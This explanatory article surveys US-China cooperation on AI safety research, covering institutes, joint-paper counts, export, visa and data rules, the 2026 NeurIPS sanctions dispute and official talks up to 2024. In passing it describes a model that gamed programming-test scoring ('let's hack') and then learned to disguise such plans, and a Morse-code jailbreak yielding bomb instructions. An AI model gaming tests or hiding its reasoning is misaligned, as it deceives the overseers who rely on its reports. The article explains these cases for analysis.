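# US-China Cooperation on AI Safety Research: The Obstacles, and the 2025 Agreement on Research Priorities

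## What cooperation on AI safety research means

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), and their scientists publish together more often than those of any other pair of countries. AI safety research is the technical work of measuring, preventing and containing harm from AI systems. American and Chinese researchers do some of this work together, but their governments have done far less. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) found that official cooperation on AI was much more limited than cooperation between universities or companies.

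In early 2025 the US and Chinese governments had no working talks on AI. They had held one dedicated dialogue, in Geneva in May 2024, but the further rounds they planned had not taken place. AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that test advanced AI systems and support safety research, did not provide another channel. Several countries had formed an international network of their institutes, but it began without China, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). When China presented its own counterpart at the AI summit in Paris that February, the American institute did not take part in the summit, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025).

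On 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries, including Chinese and American scientists, met in Singapore to decide what AI safety researchers should work on. They agreed on a list of research priorities, which Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) published as *The Singapore Consensus*. How much this agreement matters depends on what the participants agreed to do. People use "cooperation" to mean anything from a joint declaration to a shared laboratory.

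### What counts as AI safety research

The Singapore Consensus covers only technical research that makes AI more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful, and it leaves out policy research. Under this definition, designing a test for dangerous knowledge in a model is AI safety research, but drafting a rule that requires the test is not. The document also deals mainly with general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots and autonomous agents that can do a wide range of tasks. Bucknall and colleagues explicitly include technical methods for governing AI, such as a way to prove how much computing power a company used to train a model.

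Developers can use an uplift study to test whether a new model would help someone make a biological weapon. Researchers set volunteers a task, such as planning the steps of an attack on paper, and let only some of them consult the model. The gap between the two groups' results measures how much the model helps. Song and colleagues cite work on this question by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. A small gap is only weak reassurance, because a model can hold knowledge that the testers fail to draw out. One system consistently gave bomb-making instructions to users who asked in Morse code, and researchers discovered this only after its release. The Singapore drafters concluded that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

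To test whether a model deceives its operators, researchers need a situation in which the model can score well without doing what they asked. It also helps to have a record of the model's intermediate reasoning to compare with its actions. The Singapore document describes a model that searched for weaknesses in the scoring of programming problems, wrote "let's hack" in its reasoning, and produced code that passed the tests without solving the problems. When the developer trained the model to avoid such plans, it learned to disguise them instead. Measurement is unreliable here too, because deception is abstract and a test meant to detect it may pick up some quirk of the test format.

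A foreign partner would learn different things from each kind of work. Tests for biological weapons can draw on knowledge that governments guard for national security, while a study of cheating on programming problems does not need such knowledge. Safety research can also improve a model's capabilities. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. This is a safety technique, but it also makes the model perform better in general. Researchers call this kind of side effect a capability externality, and it gives a government some reason to hesitate before helping a rival's safety researchers.

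### Coordination, collaboration and cooperation

Bucknall and colleagues use "cooperation" to cover both coordination and collaboration. In "coordination", several parties acknowledge shared views, or agree to pursue common goals independently and in parallel. In "collaboration", they pursue shared goals jointly. The paper concedes that scholars of international relations and of management disagree about all of these terms, so the definitions are a convention. The distinction matters in practice because only collaboration requires the two sides to work together after a meeting ends.

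Their example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, in which ministers from 27 nations and the European Union reaffirmed a shared intent to guide AI towards beneficial uses but did not agree to act on it jointly. Their example of collaboration is a joint testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes, in which staff from both institutes worked together. The United States and China had by then coordinated once at the highest level, when their presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each country can keep that promise without the other's help.

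In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues count this as cooperation, although the help went only one way, and it is hard to say which of their narrower terms covers it. Much AI safety knowledge could spread in a similar way, with one side publishing a method and the other adopting it without any agreement between them.

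A shared list of research priorities is coordination. The Singapore contributors acknowledged common views about which problems deserve work, and each could then pursue those problems at home with separate money and models. Writing the list was technically a small collaboration, since a committee with Chinese and Western members prepared a draft and the participants revised it. But they produced a synthesis of existing research proposals and ran no joint experiment. The organisers hoped for more collaboration, and the Singapore Conference on AI's page *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives "international research collaboration" as something the document should encourage.

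Rivals can coordinate in this way without handing over a model, opening a data centre or revealing what a national laboratory knows about pathogens. The April agreement is therefore good evidence that Chinese and American scientists assessed the problems similarly, but much weaker evidence that they could work on them together.

### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats distinguish between Track I, official talks between governments, and Track II, unofficial talks between experts who do not speak for their governments. The Geneva dialogue of May 2024 was Track I, while the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between scientists from China and other countries that began in 2023, are Track II. Officials in Track I talks can make commitments for their governments and share what their governments know. Participants in Track II talks can do neither, but they can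 speak more freely and keep meeting when official relations worsen.

The Singapore meeting had features of both official and unofficial (Track II) dialogue. The contributors took part in their individual capacities, as people do in Track II. But Singaporean officials helped to write the document, and the contributors included staff of the British, Japanese and Korean safety institutes and of the European Union's AI Office. The list of contributors includes no one from a US federal agency, so the meeting was an unofficial contact between Washington and Beijing, even if it was more official for other countries.

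"Unofficial" also means something a little different on the Chinese side. Academics are among the main channels for policy ideas in China's system of government, and many of them advise senior leaders, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor on the Singapore planning committee, is an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. He could not commit his government to anything in Singapore, but he could report what he heard there.

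### The main bodies

The American institute has changed its name twice. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its duties include voluntary testing agreements with companies and evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. NIST's website now lists the institute as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards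 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The centre is small for so many duties. Its allocation was $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, the Associated Press reported in November 2026 (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House*). The centre had no permanent leader at the time and had stopped publishing its research.

China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which debuted around the Paris summit of February 2025. It is a coalition of existing institutions. The newsletter AI Safety in China lists eight founding members, including universities, state-backed laboratories and government-affiliated think tanks. Its leaders say they have the government's support. Singer and colleagues find this claim credible but could not establish the association's exact relationship with the government. As of June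 2025, CnAISDA mainly represented China in international discussions of AI and showed few signs of testing models itself.

This mismatch limits what the two national bodies could do together. A joint test like those between the US and Britain needs testers on both sides, and China's testers work for CnAISDA's members. One member, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, has evaluated the safety of AI models. Chinese evaluations cover questions familiar to Western testers, such as whether a model would advise a user on making dangerous chemicals, but they also cover outputs that the government considers harmful to the national image. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of this work is sometimes unclear.

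Tsinghua University in Beijing is the organisational centre of CnAISDA, whose listed address and telephone number are both at the university. Two of the eight members of the Singapore planning committee, Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang, came from Tsinghua.

Much of the contact between the two research communities happens through smaller organisations and third countries. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, works on AI safety and publishes the newsletter just mentioned. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, runs the IDAIS meetings. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency that regulates telecommunications and media and promotes the digital economy, supplied two of the five writing coordinators for the Singapore document.

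Some of the people involved in these dialogues also write the research about them. Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum is joint lead author of the paper that supplies the definitions above, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist on the Singapore planning committee, is a co-author. They know the dialogues at first hand, but they also have a stake in the idea that rivals can cooperate, which may have influenced their judgment that some areas of research are safe to share.

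### AI as a source of power

Both governments expect AI to make their countries richer, and neither wants to depend on the other for it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that showed Chinese developers could compete with the best in the world. Within weeks its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang and President Xi Jinping. According to Singer and colleagues, China's leaders have since pushed to spread AI rapidly through the economy and to become self-sufficient at every level of the technology. The US Department of Commerce justified the new CAISI by citing AI's promise for "economic and national security", and assigned the centre to help ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

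Militaries are interested in AI because it has many uses. The same model that helps an engineer find and repair flaws in software can help an intelligence service break into a foreign network. The United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China to keep its lead in AI.

The bodies that would have to cooperate on safety also have ties to security agencies and military suppliers. CAISI was instructed to develop its tests in coordination with the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. The China Center for Information Industry Development, a founding member of CnAISDA, has an arm that offers testing services to the military industry. Officials in either capital looking for a reason to distrust the other side's safety institute could easily point to these ties, though the ties do not show that the safety work is a pretence.

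The same test can serve both safety and rivalry. CAISI's mandate covers the capabilities of "adversary" systems and possible hidden backdoors in them. In 2026 the centre assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai had released the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, for anyone to download, so American testers could examine it for dangers without any Chinese researcher taking part.

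## Joint research and the restrictions placed on it

American testers could examine GLM-5.2 on their own, but a joint study needs authors in both countries. American and Chinese researchers often work together on AI. They wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in the decade to early 2025, according to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025), which used data from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks scientific publishing. But safety is a very small part of AI research, and both governments have made joint work harder since 2018.

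### Counting joint papers

A widely repeated figure of 9,660 joint US-China AI papers in 2021 comes from the Stanford AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022). Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology counted English-language publications, recording one US-China collaboration for each paper with authors at institutions in both countries, however many authors it had. A Chinese citizen at an American university therefore counted as an American author. The 2021 total was about five times the 2010 total and 2.7 times the 2021 total for Britain and China, the second-ranked pair. *China and the United States* (2022), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, attributes the second-ranked pair's 3,560 papers to the United States and Britain, but the AI Index chart attributes them to Britain and China.

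Later data showed that the number of joint AI papers rose slightly in 2021, although it had first appeared to fall. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* put the 2021 total 2.1% above that of 2020, and ETO found a rise of about 3%, at a time when other US-China research was falling. The South China Morning Post had compared the initial 2021 figure with more than 10,000 papers the year before, and Tech Monitor thought the likely cause of the apparent decline was the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against espionage. But the earlier Stanford report had warned that its latest year might be an undercount, because publication records arrive late. Growth in 2021 was still the slowest since 2010, so the campaign's prosecutions may have discouraged some joint work, but much less than the early reports suggested.

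*The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) examined 496,577 AI papers published between 1990 and 2021. It found that American papers had become more likely to have a Chinese co-author, while Chinese papers had become slightly less likely to have an American one since 2017. This can happen if Chinese output grows faster than American output, because the same joint papers then make up a shrinking share of the Chinese total.

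The share of China's papers with foreign co-authors also fell across the sciences. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) found a decline in all 20 fields it examined between 2018 and 2022, including 2.7 percentage points in engineering and 17.3 in psychology. If American security policy were the main cause, the sensitive fields would probably have fallen furthest, but they did not. The paper points instead to the growth of China's own research capacity. The pattern is good evidence that controls on particular technologies were not the main cause, but it is weaker evidence against measures that affect every field, such as visa refusals. The pandemic, which fell within the same years, may also have contributed.

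A more recent but narrower count comes from *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS*, which Knight wrote for the magazine Wired. It found US-China collaboration in 141 of the 5,290 papers (2.7%) that NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, accepted in 2025, compared with 134 of 4,497 (3.0%) the year before. The small change in share may mean little, because the figures cover a single conference and Knight used an AI coding tool to sort the papers. The analysis also found that 106 Chinese papers featured Llama, a family of models that the American company Meta released for download, so researchers can evidently build on work from the other country without writing papers together.

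ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimated that safety made up about 2% of AI research between 2018 and 2023, using a classifier trained on a deliberately broad definition of safety. Chinese authors had a smaller share of safety research than of AI research generally, which left Americans with fewer possible partners. That is changing quickly. ETO's *AI safety* lists 11,829 articles with American authors and 6,772 with Chinese authors for 2019 to 2024, but Chinese output grew by 365% over the period, while American output grew by 66%.

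The best evidence on joint safety papers comes from Bucknall and colleagues. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner on American safety papers and has kept that position since. But a large majority of American safety papers had no foreign author, so China leads only among the small share written with foreign partners. The series leaves out 2023 and 2024, the years in which safety research grew fastest, because the data were incomplete.

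Companies have also brought researchers together. Microsoft founded a laboratory in Beijing in 1998, now called Microsoft Research Asia. In 2015 a team there under Kaiming He introduced deep residual networks, a design that made it practical to train much deeper neural networks. Bucknall and colleagues give the laboratory as an example of how American investment in China advanced AI everywhere, though an official worried about the rivalry might see the same history as a warning.

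### American restrictions since 2018

American law generally allows a professor to write a paper with a colleague in Beijing, but it limits what she may send him, specifies what she must tell her funders, and in some cases bars him from visiting.

The Justice Department began the China Initiative in November 2018 to pursue economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. But many of its cases against academics concerned paperwork for federal research grants. Applicants must disclose foreign posts and funding, and prosecutors treated omissions as fraud or false statements. In January 2021 federal agents arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and prosecutors accused him of hiding Chinese affiliations from the Department of Energy. They dropped the case a year later. The Justice Department ended the programme in February 2022, conceding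 that it had created a perception of bias. Joint research had remained legal under the initiative, but researchers had seen that a Chinese affiliation could lead to a criminal charge.

In May 2019 the Commerce Department put the telecommunications company Huawei on the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations to which nobody may send controlled goods, software or unpublished technical knowledge without a licence. That October it added several Chinese AI companies, including iFlytek, SenseTime and Megvii, over the surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Listing does not forbid conversations or joint papers, but MIT and other American universities went further than the law required and cut research ties with companies such as Huawei and iFlytek, the South China Morning Post reported. In January 2025 the department listed Zhipu, now called Z.ai, which had signed the safety pledges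 that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul eight months earlier.

The next restrictions were on visas. A presidential proclamation of May 2020 bars Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion", the policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. Students with such ties cannot join an American safety laboratory, whatever they plan to study. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively" revoke the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. President Trump later said that Chinese students were welcome, which left applicants unsure what to expect.

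Congress tightened the funding rules in the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which bars federal agencies from funding researchers who take part in a "malign" foreign talent programme. This is, broadly, a scheme that pays scientists to transfer knowledge or conceal their ties to a country of concern such as China. Ordinary co-authorship and open conferences are still lawful. Researchers must judge whether an invitation is allowed, and they can lose a grant if they are wrong.

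The chip controls of October 2022 were much broader. They required a licence to send China the most powerful AI chips, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100, or the equipment to make advanced chips. They also restricted the help that Americans could give to advanced Chinese chip factories. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, trace the controls on semiconductors to 2020, under the first Trump administration, and count four expansions under Biden. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a more powerful chip than the rules had allowed, to approved Chinese customers.

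The restrictions affect safety researchers mainly by limiting their access to computing power. An American university cannot freely send its Chinese partner servers with advanced chips, and some experiments need many of them. However, the 2022 rules applied to hardware and did not generally stop researchers in China from renting time on chips in other countries.

Discussion in a standards committee might have counted as an illegal transfer if a listed Chinese company took part. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, the Biden administration created exemptions that let American companies work with Chinese ones on standards. It did not create a similar exemption for AI safety research.

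The two governments also narrowed the 1979 agreement under which their agencies do science together. It had lapsed in August 2024 after two short extensions. On 13 December 2024 they renewed it for five years, but limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies, including AI, so a federal laboratory cannot run a joint AI project under it. American officials also won new provisions on researcher safety and data access. Universities never needed the agreement to write papers together, and private foundations pay for many of the unofficial dialogues. This independence from government money is one reason contact survived the political freeze, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), an essay by Yaqi Li, a recent graduate in international relations.

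Universities and funders may now ask an American academic who wants a Chinese co-author to look for military links, compare names with sanctions lists and consult the Commerce Control List, which covers items such as encryption software. Bucknall and colleagues point out that few of these procedures deal with the details of a particular technology. A researcher can use them to learn that her partner's university is risky, but not whether it is risky to work together on a test for deception in chatbots.

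### Chinese restrictions

China's rules deal mostly with information that leaves the country. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, organisations must pass a government security assessment before they send "important data" abroad. Ministries and local authorities decide which data are important, so a laboratory with records of attacks on a Chinese AI service, for example, may not know in advance whether it can share them. In March 2024 the internet regulator exempted data shared in academic cooperation, provided they contain neither personal information nor important data. The exemption helps researchers share invented test questions, but is much less help with logs of real conversations, which are often full of personal information.

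China's revised Counter-Espionage Law, in force since July 2023, extended the definition of espionage beyond state secrets to other documents and data that bear on "national security and interests", a phrase the law does not define. A Chinese researcher who tells a foreign colleague about weaknesses in a widely used domestic model could reasonably wonder whether the law applies. The China Initiative created similar uncertainty in the United States, where researchers could not be sure which omissions from their disclosures would lead to prosecution.

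In late February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to visit the United States. Officials reportedly feared that travellers might reveal what Chinese laboratories could do, or that the US government might detain someone as a bargaining chip. Those who still went had to report their plans beforehand and brief the authorities afterwards. The advice was not a formal ban, and its exact scope is uncertain. It applied to travel to the United States, so meeting Americans in other countries remained possible.

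Close links between Chinese institutions and the state create a less obvious difficulty. According to China Focus, Western researchers ask whether a Chinese co-author's position is independent or follows an official line, and the answer affects which projects they consider feasible. The question matters more for a paper about governance than for a measurement that another laboratory can repeat.

### Published research and the Beijing Academy

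Much of the joint work continues lawfully because American export rules exempt published research. The rules generally do not cover information that anyone can obtain, such as a paper on a public website or freely available code. They also generally do not cover the results of "fundamental research", which is research of a kind that scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and on which the researchers have not accepted limits for commercial or national-security reasons. The exemption includes work in progress that the researchers intend to publish, so an American may send a draft to a foreign co-author or submit it to a journal without a licence.

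The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence illustrates the limits of the exemption. The academy is a non-profit laboratory whose researchers helped launch CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, in February 2025. On 25 March, the US Commerce Department added the academy and several subsidiaries of the server maker Inspur to the Entity List. The department linked them to advanced AI, supercomputers and chips for customers close to China's military. The academy called the decision baseless and asked for its withdrawal. China's Foreign Ministry routinely responds to such listings by accusing Washington of stretching the idea of national security to hold back Chinese companies.

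Suppose one of the academy's researchers met an American colleague at an open conference a month later. The American could present a published method for making a chatbot ignore its safety rules and answer questions about the method. The two could plan a paper on it and exchange drafts, as long as they meant to publish the results. The American could also point to any model whose weights were already free to download.

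A US researcher could not give a Chinese colleague a company's private test questions, the weights of an unreleased model or an advanced chip without a licence, which the Commerce Department would normally refuse. Meeting in a third country would not help, because the rules treat showing someone unpublished technical information as an export wherever it happens.

The Entity List controls what listed organisations receive and did very little to restrict what they sent out. American export law therefore did not stop the academy's staff from sharing their own papers, test results or models with Americans, but Chinese law limited what they could share.

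The exemption is a poor fit for safety research. A study of how often chatbots give biased answers is easy to publish and therefore easy to share. But researchers who write detailed questions about making a pathogen may keep them secret because publishing them would be dangerous, and they can then no longer rely on the exemption. American caution also extends to methods that look harmless. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that many safety techniques can make a rival's systems more capable.

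### The NeurIPS dispute of 2026

A year after the Beijing academy was listed, NeurIPS, the conference in Knight's count, showed how easily scientists can misread these rules. The conference is legally based in California. In March 2026 it published a policy that would have barred papers from any organisation under US sanctions, according to Baptista, a Reuters reporter. The policy replaced a narrower restriction. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* named Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC among the organisations affected. The sanctions database also included the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk.

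Chinese scientists had a large stake in the conference. Tsinghua University was the most common author affiliation on accepted papers in 2025, ahead of Google, KrASIA reported. Senior Chinese researchers resigned from NeurIPS roles, and the China Computer Federation urged its members to disengage unless the rule changed, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, announced a boycott. It accused the organisers of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges", Tang (2026) reported in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*.

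NeurIPS withdrew the policy on 27 March, four days after the apparent ban emerged, and apologised. The organisers had meant to exclude only people and organisations on the Treasury Department's list of Specially Designated Nationals, which includes drug traffickers and terrorist groups. Americans may not provide services to anyone on that list, and the conference counts peer review as a service. Huawei and Megvii appear in the Treasury's database because the government forbids Americans to buy their shares. Neither that ban nor the Entity List prevents Americans from reviewing papers by the companies' employees.

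The corrected rule, which NeurIPS published as *Institutional Eligibility*, allows submissions from organisations that are not Specially Designated Nationals. It still describes the sanctions office as part of the State Department, although the office is part of the Treasury.

The apology did not repair all the damage. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that Chinese professional bodies withdrew funding from scientists who wanted to attend, and that some Chinese researchers refused invitations to help oversee peer review. A private organisation had read an existing government restriction too broadly, though the government had issued no new one. Chinese organisations responded with a boycott that also affected academics whose universities were not on any list.

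### Commercial obstacles

AI companies would keep many things from each other even if both governments removed their controls. The leading American developers sell access to their best models and keep the weights private, because anyone who had the weights could run the model without paying. Outside researchers can query these models but cannot examine their internal workings. Several leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, have released the weights of major models, so American researchers can often study Chinese models more closely than Chinese researchers can study American ones.

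Companies also keep some of their test questions secret, because a model trained on those questions may score well without having the skill or caution the test is meant to measure. Rivals therefore have to take the published results on trust.

Companies can also keep a model's reasoning secret. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it chose not to show users the model's full reasoning and cited competitive advantage as one reason. An outside team that sees only a summary might miss evidence like the phrase "let's hack" in the reasoning of the model that cheated on programming problems.

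Access to American models has narrowed too. In July 2024 OpenAI began to block developers in China from its programming interface. Chinese competitors including Zhipu, Alibaba and Baidu responded by offering to move OpenAI's customers to their own models. In September 2025 Anthropic, the American maker of Claude, barred majority Chinese-owned companies from using its models, wherever they operated. It said such companies could face legal demands to share data with Chinese intelligence services and could use its models to compete with American firms. A Chinese-owned laboratory in Singapore can therefore no longer test Claude as an ordinary customer, even for safety research.

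The most bitter commercial dispute is about distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing ones. In January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company might have distilled its models. Anthropic made a more detailed accusation in February 2026, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

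When the journal Nature published DeepSeek's paper on R1 in September 2025, the company answered the earlier charge by denying that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the underlying model had learned from web pages, some of which contained text written by OpenAI's systems, but said it had not included this text on purpose. Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter because the American companies hold the account records, DeepSeek holds the training data, and neither side has a commercial reason to share them with the other.

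Safety researchers have to work around this suspicion. To test a model thoroughly, they may need to send it many thousands of varied questions and keep the answers, which is also what someone would do to copy it. A company that sees only the traffic may have trouble telling the two apart, and it has little reason to assume a competitor's staff are only testing.

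## Official talks and summits, November 2023 to April 2025

Only governments could change most of the rules that kept American and Chinese researchers apart. Between November 2023 and November 2024, the two governments jointly endorsed several documents on AI risk, but they did not set up any joint research or loosen any export rules for it.

### Bletchley and Woodside

Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the time. They accepted that such systems could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either through misuse or by acting in ways people did not intend.

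The commitments were loose. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the countries resolved to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation and to support an inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety. They would write their own policies, work together "as appropriate", and allow for differences in national circumstances and law. They set no deadline or budget, and no way to check whether countries had followed through. But China had now accepted in writing that people might lose control of advanced AI, and that this called for international research.

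On the second day, a smaller group discussed how governments and companies could work together to test new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as ten countries, the European Union and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. China had joined the summit's general declaration but was not among the participants in this more practical discussion.

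Two weeks later, on 15 November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, near San Francisco. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) devotes one sentence to AI, in which the leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI through government talks. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) confirmed the agreement, but the Carnegie Endowment (2023) noted that the official Chinese statement was vaguer than the American one and mentioned AI alongside matters such as counter-narcotics. Neither government specified who would meet, how often, or what they would discuss. According to The Washington Times (2023), American critics were already warning that Beijing could not be trusted.

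### The Geneva meeting

The two governments took six months to arrange the talks. On 14 May 2024, about nine officials from each side met for seven hours in a Geneva hotel, according to The Japan Times (2024).

Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, which included officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. The Commerce Department enforced the chip controls and housed the US AI Safety Institute. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

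American officials ruled out joint research before the meeting began, saying the talks would not promote "any form of technical collaboration" and that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation" (Nextgov, *US, China to meet on AI risks*, 2024). One official added that China's rapid use of AI in civilian, military and security work often undermined the security of the United States and its allies (BusinessLIVE, 2024). The administration still wanted to talk because the United States had long discussed safety with competitors and because it could raise its concerns directly.

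Afterwards each government published its own account. *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) called the discussion "candid and constructive" and reported that the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. It gave no examples. The Chinese foreign ministry's account, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, called for the United Nations to take the leading role in governing AI and objected sternly to American "restrictions and pressure". Both accounts acknowledged that AI carries risks, but the meeting produced no decisions or joint statement, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024).

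More detailed accounts came out two years later, mainly from Americans. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese officials had treated fears of runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, describes a meeting between leading American technical experts and Chinese diplomats who complained about chips. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, gives a similar account but concludes that the two sides had expected different conversations.

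The contrast between experts and diplomats is probably oversimplified. Government officials led both delegations, and the Chinese one included the ministries that fund AI research and write AI rules. Chinese participants have not given a comparable account of what they said about runaway AI. They did protest about American restrictions, as their government announced.

Many people expected another round, but the talks did not continue. Helen Toner, an analyst at Georgetown University, had said at the time that whether they continued would be the real test, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Xi and his foreign minister had believed in the talks and authorised them, but with much less urgency than the Americans, as part of a longer process. China had also gained nothing on chips, and the coming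 American election may have given both sides a reason to wait. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but found it not particularly interested. The two governments did not agree to hold another dialogue until May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

### Seoul and the United Nations

A week after the Geneva talks, South Korea and Britain held a second AI summit in Seoul. China attended the ministers' session but did not join the Seoul Ministerial Statement, although it was only a statement of intent and signing it would have had little downside for China.

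Zhipu joined separate pledges in which AI developers promised to publish their plans for handling severe risks, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below limits they had set. Siddiqui and colleagues take Zhipu's participation as a sign that China's private sector was still engaged. It is a modest sign, since Zhipu was one company and the pledges were voluntary.

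China may have stayed out of the Seoul statement partly because it preferred to work through the United Nations. The host of a summit chooses the guests and leads the drafting, but in the General Assembly China has a vote like every other member and can count on support from many developing countries. American officials therefore had reason to worry that a leading role for the United Nations would weaken their own influence.

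In 2024, the United States and China co-sponsored each other's resolutions on AI in the UN General Assembly. The Assembly adopted the American resolution, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, in March, and the Chinese resolution, on helping developing countries build their capacity in AI, in July. Both resolutions applied only to non-military AI, and General Assembly resolutions are not legally binding.

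The American resolution concentrated on the qualities a system should have, while the Chinese one concentrated on who gets access to the technology. The Chinese resolution called for a "non-discriminatory business environment", a phrase that China could easily use to argue against the chip controls. Each government could support the other's resolution without changing its own policy.

### The statement on nuclear weapons

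Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, eleven days after Donald Trump won the American election. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). It was the first time the two countries had said this together.

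That sentence took more than a year to negotiate. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, explains that Chinese officials are generally sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk. Russia had also opposed similar wording in international bodies, so China could not agree to it without visibly departing from the Russian position. A reporter in Lima pointed out that China had refused earlier that autumn to sign a document on AI and nuclear launches from a different meeting in Seoul. Sullivan would not say what had changed Beijing's mind.

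The sentence is a political statement, not a treaty, and includes no means of checking compliance. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so either military could still have AI analyse radar data or recommend targets without breaching it. Sullivan did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI, but he told reporters that the two countries had to "start somewhere", according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024).

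McGuire thinks the agreement was sensible but a poor model for others. In his view, nuclear weapons are probably the only military field where both countries would give up AI's advantages, while a broader safety agreement would probably limit China's AI development. Sullivan regards the agreement as proof that the two rivals can manage risks together. It does show that they could agree on AI without settling their dispute over chips, since Xi complained about the export controls at the same meeting and Biden defended them. But neither president had to give up any technology he wanted. Sullivan said he had no assurances that Trump would honour the agreement.

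### The network of safety institutes

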